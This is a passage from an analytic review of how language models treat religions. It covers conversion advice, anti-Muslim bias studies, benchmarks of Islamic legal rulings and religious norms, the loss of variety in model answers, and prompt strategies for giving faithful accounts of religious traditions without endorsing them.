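One of the paper's examples compares two answers from GPT-5.4 to a Protestant. To the user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, it listed shunning, social isolation and "information control", and recommended reading the testimonies of former members. To the user drawn to Orthodox Christianity, it mentioned possible misunderstanding from family and suggested attending services, talking to a priest and reading two introductory books. The judge gave the answers 2 and 5. (Orthodox Christianity isn't one of the 14 identities,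 so this comparison is an illustration and not part of the main results.)

Concern about shunning can't fully explain the scores, though, because it happens to people who leave. If models were responding only to that risk, their answers would be cautious when a Witness wanted to become a Catholic, and might mention that her parents could stop speaking to her. Instead, the answers encouraged leaving. They may reflect a view that leaving is worth being shunned, but that is a judgement about the religion, and a user who asked for the model's thoughts may not realise how much of the answer depends on it.

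Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that a model could defensibly be cautious about every conversion or supportive of every one, but not supportive of some and cautious about others. He said one could write a list of grievances about any religion. His standard is too strict if it means equally long lists of warnings, because some groups do treat former members more harshly than others. It would be fairer to require the same warning wherever the same risk exists. Researchers could test this by describing communities that shun former members, in both favoured and disfavoured religions, and checking whether models mention the risk equally often for each religion, both to people joining and to people leaving.

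### Differences between models, and their cause

Anthropic's three models discouraged conversion on average, and all the others encouraged it. This average affects how answers read but doesn't show whether a model is even-handed, since a model whose answers were all rated 3 would be as even-handed as one whose answers were all rated 6. Of the six models that the researchers examined most closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the 14 identities most evenly, but the judge still rated its answer to a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses 1.

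Grok 4.20 was by far the most uneven model. For every identity, more than a fifth of its answers scored 1, 2, 6 or 7, which the researchers count as strongly persuasive. But DeepSeek Chat v3.1 wrote the clearest endorsement. Replying to an agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints, it spoke as a member of the Church ("we believe in continuing revelation") and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user to learn more. Grok's remark about grace attributed the idea to Christians but still helped make the answer one-sided, so attributing religious claims to believers doesn't by itself make a model fair between religions.

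Israelsen and colleagues found that the religion being rated accounted for 30.2% of the variation in ratings and the model for 14.8%. The interaction between the two accounted for another 21.1%, meaning that different models treated the same religions differently. About 34% remained unexplained. The researchers combine the model and interaction shares, for a total of 35.9%, and argue that training text alone is unlikely to produce such large differences between models. They therefore suppose that tuning after the first stage of training plays a crucial role.

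That is plausible, but the percentages are weak evidence for it. The 14.8% reflects how encouraging each model is in general, so it would be there even if every model treated all religions alike. Only the 21.1% concerns differences in which religions models favour. Tuning could cause these differences, but so could the training text, which companies select and filter differently. The 30.2% that models share could also come from tuning rather than text. Companies may have tuned their models to respond cautiously to groups that critics describe as controlling, which would make the models all less favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses.

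The study included no base models. Meta and DeepSeek have published base versions of some of their models, so a researcher could present the user's message as a post on an advice forum, let a base model write the reply, and have the same judge rate it. If the replies already praised Catholicism and warned against Jehovah's Witnesses, those preferences would not come from tuning.

Wingate himself guesses that the training text plays a larger part. He thinks that the web contains a great deal of hostile writing about Jehovah's Witnesses and atheists, and that models picked up this hostility. Early models also picked up hostility to Jews and Muslims, but researchers publicised that problem and the companies worked on it. He suspects that nobody did the same for hostility to the Witnesses.

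### Early findings about Muslims

The history of anti-Muslim bias partly supports Wingate's account. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021), Abid, Farooqi and Zou tested the base model GPT-3. When they gave it the opening words "Two Muslims walked into a", it continued with violence about 66% of the time. The figure was between 5% and 15% for Christians, Jews, Buddhists and others. Because the model had not been tuned, the association almost certainly came from the training text.

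In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney tried to replicate the result on InstructGPT and found few violent continuations and only a weak bias. However, when they replaced the names of religions with common personal names associated with those religions, violent continuations became several times more frequent. Tuning had apparently reduced violent responses to the word "Muslim" without removing the model's underlying associations with Muslims. A newer model, an early version of ChatGPT, showed a much stronger bias with both kinds of prompt.

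All these models are obsolete, but the studies are still useful because they are among the few that tested models on religious topics both before and after tuning. They suggest that tuning can suppress a religious bias that models learned from text, at least in the form developers check for, and that a later round of tuning can bring it back.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests for the same bias in the ways people use models now. The benchmark has 1,200 prompts, each in five versions that differ only in whether the person mentioned is Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Models answer some prompts directly and some after reasoning step by step. In others they act as agents that screen job applicants, assess loans, moderate posts or summarise refugees' claims. The case files are deliberately borderline, so a fair model could decide either way but should not decide differently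 for Muslims.

MIRAGE doesn't yet provide evidence about how models behave. The abstract gives large figures for anti-Muslim bias, but Mohammad and Sheikh state later in the paper that their numbers are placeholders, and they label the charts as illustrative until the experiments are rerun.

The headline figure for the agent tasks can be high even for a fair model, because it averages the size of the difference between decisions about a Muslim and decisions about someone else, ignoring its direction. A fair model that approved borderline loans at random half the time would score 50 percentage points, because two random decisions differ half the time. Averaging five decisions per case would only lower the score to about 25 points. Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report the signed difference, which would be close to zero for a fair model and is the better figure to use when real results appear.

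### Favouring believers and explaining their reasons

Bias against believers and distortion of their moral reasoning are separate faults, and a model can have either without the other. For example, a bank's model could reject Muslim applicants more often than others yet accurately explain why most Islamic jurists forbid interest.

The conversion study measures only how encouraging an answer is, so a religion can score well even when the model misrepresents the religion's reasons for converting. The researchers found that supportive answers often appealed to authenticity and self-realization, with phrases such as "Trust the longing". Few priests would call this the main reason to become Catholic, since the Church argues that its teaching is true and that Christ founded it. A model that encourages conversion because it feels authentic favours Catholicism but leaves out the Church's own reasons.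 GPT-5.4's reply about Orthodox Christianity scored only 5, but it advised the user to convert only if persuaded that Orthodoxy is true, which is much closer to how an Orthodox priest would argue.

The answer in which Grok discouraged a Catholic from becoming a Buddhist has both faults. Grok wrote that in most forms of Buddhism, salvation comes "by your own effort alone". But Pure Land Buddhists, who are numerous in East Asia, rely on the help of Amitabha Buddha to be reborn in his paradise. Grok named Pure Land as an option later in the answer. It could correct this error and still discourage the user just as strongly.

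It can be hard to tell whether a difference in style is a fault. In a study published in *Socius*, the sociologist Joshua Tom and colleagues had models write sermons for clergy of different races and religions. The sermons for evangelical pastors were easier to read than those for rabbis and imams, according to CSDE's *Tom Publishes Article on Religion and Racial Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from the University of Washington's demography centre. The models may have assumed that evangelicals are less educated. But real sermons may differ in the same way, since a rabbi who works through a passage of Talmud will use longer sentences and more unfamiliar words than a pastor telling a story. Without real sermons for comparison, the difference could be a stereotype or an accurate imitation. Readability also doesn't show whether the sermons for rabbis make arguments that a rabbi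 would make.

*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of religious framing in AI financial advice, summarises two older findings that are closer to moral reasoning. Kucuk and Kocyigit found in 2023 that models answering moral dilemmas drew disproportionately on the Abrahamic religions, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. In another experiment, models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew, and the Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian.

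If current models still behave this way, a company that got its model to mention religion more often might mostly add Christian, Jewish and Muslim reasons. The change would raise the model's AllFaith score, but a Hindu who asked about caring for her father might hear about the commandment to honour one's parents and nothing about dharma.

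## How accurately models state religious rulings and arguments

Getting models to mention religion more often would do little good if they described it inaccurately. Several research groups have asked models what a religion teaches and compared the answers with the tradition's own texts. The most detailed tests concern Islamic law, whose scholars have recorded their rulings and disagreements for more than a thousand years.

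### One question, four schools

Most Sunni Muslims follow one of four schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i or Hanbali. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) built a test called FiqhQA from the rulings of all four schools. One of its questions is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere.

The schools agree that Muhammad once performed the funeral prayer in absentia, for the Negus, the king of Abyssinia who had sheltered early Muslims. Malik and Abu Hanifa held that this was a special privilege of the Prophet, so the law doesn't prescribe it for anyone else. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal held that authentic reports establish the practice, and that anyone who calls it a privilege must produce evidence. Jurists accept that Muhammad had some privileges, such as marrying more than four wives, but they disagree about what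 to assume when the reports don't indicate whether a practice was one.

Suppose a family in Morocco, where the Maliki school predominates, asks a model whether they can perform the funeral prayer for an uncle buried in Canada. "Yes, because the Prophet prayed for the Negus" presents the Shafi'i and Hanbali ruling as if all Muslims held it. "Scholars differ, so do what comforts your family" correctly reports the disagreement, but it omits their own school's ruling and replaces an argument about evidence with one about comfort. A better answer can still be short: "The Maliki school says no, because it considers that prayer a privilege of the Prophet. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools allow it, because they don't accept that privilege without proof."

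### Accuracy by school and language

FiqhQA has 120 questions on worship, marriage and divorce. Each has an answer for each of the four schools in both English and Arabic, making 960 answers in all. GPT-4o drafted the answers from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law, and people checked them. Atif and colleagues asked six models for each school's ruling and had GPT-4o mark the responses as correct, partly correct or wrong. The table shows the percentage that were fully correct.

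| Model | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | English average | Arabic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 | 28 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Allam | 22 | 27 | 21 | 26 | 24 | 9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 11 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 15 | 7 |

All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would score. The gaps between schools and languages are more informative.

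GPT-4o did 19 points better on Hanafi rulings than on Maliki ones. With 120 questions per school, chance could easily produce Fanar's 7-point spread but is unlikely to produce 19. The researchers write that Gemini doesn't share this disparity, although their figures show a 16-point gap. They suspect that Hanafi rulings are the most common online. Errors in the answer key could also explain the disparity, because the researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several mistakes they noticed. If most of those corrections were to Hanafi entries, correct answers about the other schools would more often have been marked wrong. But uncorrected errors should have had a similar effect in Arabic, where GPT-4o's Hanafi advantage nearly disappears (30%, against 26% to 29% for the others).

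Averages by school can also hide flattening, because a model that ignored the school in the question and always gave the most common ruling would still be right wherever the schools agree. The share of questions on which a model gets all four schools right would be more revealing. For GPT-4o in English, that share can't exceed 37%, its score for the Maliki school, and it would be 4% if the model's successes across schools were independent.

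GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers was 18 percentage points lower in Arabic than in English, but its share of wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. Most of the difference was in answers marked "partly correct". An answer that vaguely blends several schools would probably get that mark, but so might a correct answer with extra detail, as Atif and colleagues acknowledge. Human markers also agreed less with one another in Arabic than in English. The scores may therefore understate how accurate the models are in Arabic.

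*IslamTrust*, another benchmark, tests only ethical principles that the Sunni schools agree on, so a model could get a perfect score and still give the Moroccan family a ruling from the wrong school.

### When a model should decline to answer

Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that saying "I don't know" is half of knowledge. To test whether models could admit ignorance, they gave the three best models 48 of the questions in each language, with a warning to do so at the slightest doubt "or you will go to jail". In a stricter version, they added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for any mistake.

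With the first warning, Gemini declined to answer 90% of the Arabic questions but only 20% of the English ones. GPT-4o answered every English question and got 45% of them wrong. Fanar's refusals in English fell from 25% to 4% with the stricter warning, even though it should have made models more cautious, and 54% of Fanar's answers were wrong. In Arabic, Fanar declined 84% of the questions with the same warning.

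A model should decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong, but these figures don't show whether the models did. With the warning, Gemini declined 90% of the questions and gave incorrect answers to only about 1%. Without it, Gemini had been completely wrong on just 23% of the full set of Arabic questions. If the 48 questions were typical of that set, about three-quarters of its refusals replaced answers that would have been at least partly right. Comparing each model's answers to the same question with and without the warning would show how many refusals were useful. Fanar's refusal rate swung from 84% to 4%, which suggests that its refusals depended more on language and wording than on whether it could answer correctly.

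### Conditions, sources and reasons

FiqhQA mostly tests rulings. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether models can explain and apply them. Its 718 English questions come from 38 books written across 1,200 years and cover seven schools, including two Shia ones. OpenAI's o3 checked the models' answers against answers that an expert in Islamic law had extracted from the books. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the 13 tasks when the prompt included no worked examples.

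| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the author cites another jurist, and whom | 83 | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| List the conditions of a ruling | 34 | 44 | 56 | 3 |
| Explain the reason for a ruling | 63 | 83 | 78 | 29 |
| Apply a principle to a new case | 12 | 75 | 83 | 33 |
| Compare jurists' positions | 5 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

Models did much better at explaining reasons than at listing conditions, although the experts had classed explaining as the harder task. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can discuss general principles fluently but lack exact knowledge of the texts.

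Differences in marking may explain part of the gap. When asked why Hanafis forbid selling one debt for another, Claude gave four reasons and got full marks, though the answer key had only two. But when a model adds two extra conditions to a list, the judge counts them as invented. A model that mentions every plausible reason will usually include the right ones, so a thorough but unfocused answer scores well when the task is to give reasons and badly when it is to list conditions.

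The answer key can also be wrong. The researchers' main example is a question about *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later. According to their key, Abu Hanifa required the contract to state six things, including the quantity and the due date. Claude also listed the availability of the goods and the place of delivery, and the judge marked both as hallucinations. But both appear to be part of Hanafi law. The *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual, attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa, and the seventh is naming the place of delivery when the goods are costly to carry. It also requires the goods to be available from the time of the contract until delivery.

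The best overall score, 67.65% for GPT-5 with worked examples in the prompt, is an average of the 13 task scores, so the five comparison questions count as much as 267 questions about whether a given book covers a topic. With examples, GPT-5 got three of the five comparison questions right instead of one, which added 3.1 points to its overall score. That score rose by only 2.2 points, so its average on the other tasks fell slightly. Five questions are also too few to show whether models can distinguish between the schools, and the paper's sample comparison is between Abu Hanifa and his student Abu Yusuf, both of the Hanafi school.

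The test's 51 questions with false assumptions are more useful. One states that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three attend, but the Hanafi rule requires two. With examples in the prompt, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted four of the 51 assumptions, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. A weaker model could easily confirm a user's mistaken memory of his own school's ruling.

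### The right ruling for the wrong reason

A model can state a religious ruling correctly and still misrepresent the tradition by leaving out some of its reasons. For example, a model might say that the Catholic Church opposes IVF because clinics discard embryos. The Church does give that reason, but its 1987 instruction also rejected IVF when no embryo dies, because IVF separates conception from the couple's sexual union. A reader who knew only the first reason would wrongly expect the Church to approve of a clinic that implants every embryo.

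Researchers could therefore test a model's reasons by asking about the ruling and then about a case in which the tradition's reason and a generic one lead to different answers.

| Teaching | Generic reason | Test case | The tradition's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics should not use IVF | Clinics discard embryos | The clinic implants every embryo | Still wrong |
| Jews may not eat pork | Pork used to carry disease | Pork from a parasite-free farm | Still forbidden |
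| Muslims may not drink wine | Drunkenness does harm | A sip too small to affect anyone | Still forbidden |
| Theravada monks must refuse meat from an animal killed for them | Eating meat is cruel | A share of a family's ordinary dinner | Allowed |

Religious traditions sometimes give generic reasons themselves. Maimonides, who was a physician, thought that the foods the Torah forbids are unwholesome, so a model that mentions health when explaining the ban on pork has a basis in Jewish thought. But he did not conclude that Jews could eat pork once it became safe, and a model that drew this conclusion would misrepresent his view.

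None of these benchmarks counts how often models give the right ruling but justify it in terms of harm or personal autonomy. In the refusal experiment, Atif and colleagues told models not to cite proofs from the Quran or Muhammad's example. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, on which a guess is right a quarter of the time, and acknowledges that a model that picks the right ruling may not produce it unprompted. Elmahjub and colleagues come closest by asking models to apply a principle. One question applies the rule against selling what you don't own to a man who sells a car he plans to buy next week. GPT-5 got nine of these 12 questions right and Claude ten, but the questions name the principle, so they don't test which reason a model would choose if a user asked only for a ruling.

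Models seem to be worse at citing sources than at stating rulings, which matters because a believer who wants to check a ruling with an imam needs the source too. In a pilot study, *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, AI agents scored three systems' answers to prompts taken from Islamic blogs. All three scored lower for citations than for Islamic accuracy. GPT-4o got 3.38 for citations and 3.93 for accuracy, and Fanar got 1.82 and 2.76.

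### Norms from four religions

These tests can't show how well a model follows a Talmudic argument or a Catholic natural law argument. *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* (Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) covers more religions, but in much less depth. Its dataset, BRAND, contains 2,417 Buddhist, Christian, Hindu and Muslim norms in English and Bengali, such as not charging interest on a loan. Five models had to name the religion a norm belongs to, or label the norm "expected", "normal" or "taboo" within a religion. The models could answer only in one word, so the test doesn't cover reasons.

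In Bengali, Llama 3 identified 98.7% of the norms specific to Islam but only 48.3% of those specific to Buddhism. It also attributed many Hindu and Christian norms to Islam, and the published error rates imply that only about six in ten of its "Islam" answers were correct. A model that answers "Islam" whenever it is uncertain will identify nearly every Islamic norm, so the higher score does not show that Llama 3 was twice as accurate about Islam.

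The models often mislabelled norms that a religion merely permits, an error that matters more for moral advice. In English, Llama labelled only 8% of these norms correctly, and all five models usually called them "expected". A model that did this in conversation might tell a Muslim that Islam encourages eating beef, which it only allows. The definitions partly explain the error, since "expected" covers anything "widely accepted and encouraged" and many permitted things are widely accepted.

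BRAND is also a weak standard of accuracy, because ChatGPT and DeepSeek generated roughly 70% of its norms. Two religious studies graduates reviewed all the norms, but they represented only two religious backgrounds. When a model disagrees with the answer key, the mistake may be in the key, for example in another model's summary of Buddhism.

### How researchers measure lost variety

A model can misrepresent the range of views within a religion even when each of its answers is accurate. For example, if Catholics disagree about contraception but a model asked a hundred times to speak as a Catholic always gives the same view, its answers together would mislead readers about how much Catholics agree. Measuring this requires many answers to the same question.

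Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, did this for 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They did not test religion. They recruited 3,200 people and compared their free-text answers with those of four models that they had told to speak as, for example, a woman or a person with impaired vision. They collected 100 answers per group for each question and converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. One of their four measures is

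> variety = average over all pairs of answers of (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a hundred paraphrases of one opinion would have a diversity score close to 0. The other measures were the share of distinct words and phrases, the spread of the vectors, and how many points on a five-point scale the answers covered.

On nearly every measure, the models varied less than people in the same group. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points. Making GPT-4's word choice more random turned its text into nonsense before the meaning became as varied as people's.

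The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. In many cases, the models' answers resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not seeing images of crowds at the border. A model speaking as a Hindu might similarly bring karma into an answer about parking fines, but testing this would require running the study with Hindus.

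Wang and colleagues blame the flattening on training that rewards the likeliest text. This is not quite right for a base model. If 70% of the relevant text takes one view and 30% the other, a model that gives the first view probability q has an average loss of

> −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when q is 0.7, so this kind of training rewards a model for preserving the minority view. Tuning seems a more likely cause, since it can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. One model tested was tuned on data without moralizing answers, and it was flat too. But it learned from conversations that ChatGPT wrote, so it could have picked up ChatGPT's narrowness.

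Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They coded half the stories for religion and the other half for caste, then compared the shares with census figures. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual. Showing the model its earlier stories and asking for "a different story" barely reduced the overrepresentation in three of the states. Such a request can produce a new plot with the same religion. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they asked explicitly for diverse values.

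The variety that did appear was often superficial. In Odisha, the model wrote more stories about tribal customs but called the people "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18% of the caste names there were invented. It also wrote about far more marriages between castes than occur in reality. The rate was close to what would result from choosing the bride's and groom's castes independently:

> share of mixed marriages = sum over castes of p(1 − p)

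Here p is a caste group's share of the population. With invented shares of 30%, 45% and 25%, the formula gives 64.5%. The model seems to have given its characters caste labels but not the customs that determine whom people marry. An answer about religious ethics can have the same fault if it names Hindus, Jews and Muslims but gives each the same advice.

Seth and colleagues measured who appears in stories, not whether a model can explain what those people believe. GPT-4 Turbo might have described a Muslim funeral well if asked to.

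### Scarce texts, weak language coverage or tuning

ZMO, a Berlin research centre that studies Muslim societies, argues that a model's answers about Islam depend on which texts exist in digital form, which ones developers select, and how well those texts cover each language. This is plausible, but the benchmarks only partly test it.

FiqhQA and BRAND each ask the same questions in two languages, so they can show that language affects the answers, but not why. A shortage of texts seems unlikely to explain the worse answers in Arabic, since most classical Islamic law is written in it. Weak Arabic doesn't seem to be a sufficient explanation either, because Fanar and Allam, which were built for both Arabic and English, also scored lower in Arabic. In BRAND, when models wrongly attributed a norm shared by several religions to just one, they tended to pick Islam in Bengali, while in English some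 picked Christianity more often. The models may have learned which religion people usually discuss in each language, as most Bengali speakers are Muslim.

Worked examples in the prompt helped so little that Elmahjub and colleagues infer Islamic legal texts are largely missing from training data. But an example about selling weapons wouldn't supply the conditions for a *salam* contract, whether or not the model had read about them. The researchers also chose books that people seldom discuss online, to stop models from reciting memorised passages. The models' scores may therefore underestimate how well they know common rulings.

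By contrast, Seth and colleagues argue that scarcity can't explain why Muslims are nearly absent from the stories, because plenty of digital text by and about Indian Muslims exists. They suspect that models amplify whichever group is already most common, but they did not measure the training text. If 97% of online stories about weddings in Rajasthan are Hindu, a model that wrote Hindu weddings 97% of the time would be matching that proportion, not amplifying it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, so a researcher could count the Hindu and Muslim weddings in it, or the Hanafi and Maliki rulings, and compare the counts with what the models write.

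None of these studies compared a base model with its tuned version, so they can't show whether tuning makes models less accurate about religion. Tuning would be at fault if, for example, a base model correctly completed "In the Maliki school, the funeral prayer for an absent person is" but its tuned version replied that scholars differ and the family should do what brings them comfort.

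## Ways to get a faithful account without endorsement

If a model keeps offering comfort instead to a user who wants the Maliki ruling on the funeral prayer, she can only change what she asks. Developers can also add instructions, supply religious texts or tune the model further. Comparing these methods requires a standard for the answer they should produce.

### What counts as faithful

An account of a religious argument is faithful if informed adherents recognise the argument as theirs and if it shows where they disagree with one another. To avoid endorsement, it should also attribute each religious claim to the people who hold it and take no side on whether they are right. A good sermon presents an argument that adherents recognise, but it also endorses that argument. A reference book that mentions only discarded embryos when it explains Catholic opposition to IVF is neutral but incomplete,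 because the Church also objects to separating conception from sex between spouses.

The adherents have to be informed, because many Catholics know only that half and might accept it as complete. Believers can also dislike an accurate account, for example because it mentions dissenters they consider heretics. It therefore makes sense to ask Hanafi scholars about the Hanafi argument and Shafi'i scholars about the Shafi'i one, without letting either group veto the other's part.

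Taking no side on a religion's truth doesn't stop a model from correcting a user about what the religion teaches, or about medicine.

### The ideological Turing test

In a 2011 post on Econlib, the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check the first condition. Paul Krugman had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested an *ideological Turing test*. He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Whoever fooled more readers would count as understanding the other side better.

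The test is easy to run badly. The law professor Ilya Somin tried it by writing liberal arguments on his blog, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) attributes this partly to readers already knowing he was a libertarian, which put them on their guard.

Leah Libresco ran the test with Christians and atheists on her religion blog and describes the results in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*. One Catholic passed easily as an atheist because many atheist judges assumed that no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. Christians did better overall in the first year, but Libresco blamed her questions, which made atheist answers easy to guess. When she asked stranger questions the next year, some atheists accused one another of being fakes. One reader pointed out that a liberal Christian who answered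 honestly had done poorly because judges associated liberalism with atheism. Judges can therefore favor a stereotype over an accurate account of a minority view.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adopts the test as a goal, saying that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The evaluation in the post instead compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers in each pair show similar depth, engagement and evidence. Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Two equally shallow answers could score well, because no liberal or conservative checks whether the answers represent their views.

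Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. An answer that says "scholars differ" without explaining what they argue has the same fault.

A version for religion could give Maliki scholars two explanations of a ruling, one by a Maliki scholar and one by a model, and ask them to pick the scholar's. If the model understood the argument perfectly, the judges would be right half the time. With about 190 independent judgements, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a success rate of 60%. An editor should first put both texts into the same plain style, or judges may identify the model by its prose rather than its theology. Both texts should also attribute their claims, so that the model doesn't have to pretend to be a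 believer. Each judge should mark any step she would reject, because a model could otherwise pass by repeating what most Malikis say and omitting everything hard to explain.

### A benchmark of four instructions

The easiest way to improve an answer is to change the instructions. In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) compared four versions of the instructions on 120 scenarios in which people ask for Christian guidance. He calls the benchmark's design Protestant. Chao works at Fide AI, which describes itself as an independent institute for evaluating AI on matters of faith.

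The first version gives the model no guidance. The second, a guided default, tells it to show its reasoning, cite only sources it can support, respect the user's freedom to decide, and refer people in danger to someone who can help. The third adds the user's tradition, and the fourth also asks the model to show where faithful Christians disagree. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered under all four versions, and three other models scored the answers from 0 to 100.

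| Kind of question | No guidance | Guided default | Tradition added | Perspectives compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core doctrine, such as the Trinity | 84.5 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 84.8 |
| Disputes between churches, such as infant baptism | 88.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 90.9 |
| Less certain matters, such as the end times | 90.1 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 91.0 |
| Pastoral problems, such as abuse or grief | 85.7 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.6 |
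| All questions | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.0 |

The guided default improved every model, by 2.1 to 5.8 points. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the instructions cover much of what the models are scored on. For example, the score that rose the most, from 85.9 to 96.7, was the one of the five for recommending help when a user needs it, which is also in the instructions.

Fide AI had not yet had theologians check the scores. As a stopgap, Chao asked GPT-5.4 to review 30 scenarios as five different Christians, including a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic and an Eastern Orthodox Christian. These simulated reviewers scored lower than the judges, by 6.5 points with no guidance, 9.0 for the guided default and 12.3 for comparing perspectives. Chao concludes that the guided default's advantage is probably sound but "somewhat inflated". If the same gaps held for the whole benchmark, that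 advantage would shrink from 4 points to about 1.5, and comparing perspectives would score about 4 points worse than giving no guidance.

The simulated reviewers are also weak evidence. Their scores for theological and pastoral quality agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A Baptist can judge whether an answer states Catholic teaching accurately, but agreement this close may only mean that one model simulated all five reviewers. Kirk and colleagues found the same problem when GPT-4o stood in for PRISM's participants.

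The benchmark also doesn't consistently test whether a model takes no side. If an answer on core doctrine denies the historic creeds, its score cannot exceed 49, and judges mark down answers that treat core beliefs as optional. Suppose a user asks whether Christians can think of the Father, Son and Spirit as three gods. A model can report that Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches reject this, without endorsing their view. It could accurately add that Latter-day Saints, who consider themselves Christians, believe in three distinct beings. A judge following these rules might mark the answer down for that addition. The low score for comparing perspectives on core doctrine may therefore partly reflect what the benchmark's designer believes Christians must agree on.

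### Naming the tradition and asking for its reasons

A prompt can name the school as well as the religion and ask for the argument before the ruling. The woman with the funeral question could write, "What does the Maliki school say about a funeral prayer for someone buried abroad? Name the report or principle that Maliki jurists rely on, explain how they read it, and then give the ruling."

In Chao's benchmark, adding the user's tradition made no clear difference overall, but it raised the average from 90.1 to 91.2 on the 16 scenarios that called for an answer from a particular tradition. That gain is small and comes from few scenarios, but it appeared where the user's tradition should affect the answer. A Baptist and a Catholic need different answers about baptism, for example, but not about a suicidal friend. Kadous and colleagues saw a much larger effect when a user stated a faith and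 a wish to live by it, perhaps because their prompts gave the model so little context without that sentence.

A label conveys little about what a particular person believes. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, predicted people's ratings from their demographic traits or from a written description of their values, which a model had inferred from some of their earlier ratings. The descriptions usually gave better predictions. The main exception was a survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's party helps a great deal. Similarly, "I keep kosher at home but not when I travel" gives a model more information than "I am Jewish", though EVALUESTEER showed that models can overlook such a sentence in a long profile.

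Asking a model to answer as a believer is riskier than asking it to explain what believers argue, because the answer may be the kind of outsider's imitation that Wang and colleagues found. A prompt such as "Explain how Hindus who disagree about this would each argue" gives the model no role to play.

Putting the reasons first should help because a model bases each sentence on what it has already written, so after "Yes" it will tend to produce reasons for yes. Chao's guided default, which asked for transparent reasoning and careful citation, raised the score for grounding and evidence from 84.3 to 88.5. But it also changed several other things, so the order of the answer may have had little to do with the increase.

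When a model is asked for citations, its usual failure is to invent a source. A false citation can look as convincing as a real one, so the user should ask for a title and chapter and look up at least the source that the ruling depends on. The user can also change the case, as in the earlier example of a clinic that implants every embryo, and check whether the model's reason still leads to the tradition's answer.

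### Putting several views side by side

Asking models to compare perspectives, which seems a natural way to avoid taking sides, did worse than expected in Chao's benchmark. He concludes that comparison helps with disputes between churches, where the comparison prompt beat no guidance by 2.2 points. But that prompt also contained the guidance in the guided default, and models scored slightly higher with the guided default alone. The request to compare therefore added no measurable benefit even on the questions best suited to it, perhaps because many of them already asked for a comparison.

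The most common fault in this condition was a false claim about a source, which judges found in 54 of 2,198 answers. A model that describes more traditions has more chances to make a mistake. If it describes each tradition accurately 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will describe four without a mistake about 81% of the time.

A comparison can also make the traditions look more alike than they are. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to list competing moral views, illustrates this. It used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that might bear on 31,000 everyday situations, such as lying to protect a friend's feelings. The researchers then asked a varied group of Americans whether the lists left out any of their own perspectives.

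| Importance of religion to the participant | Participants | Reported a missing perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Not religious | 210 | 27.5% |
| Religious, but not important | 39 | 37.2% |
| Moderately important | 72 | 37.0% |
| Very important | 76 | 33.8% |
| Centre of my life | 65 | 30.2% |

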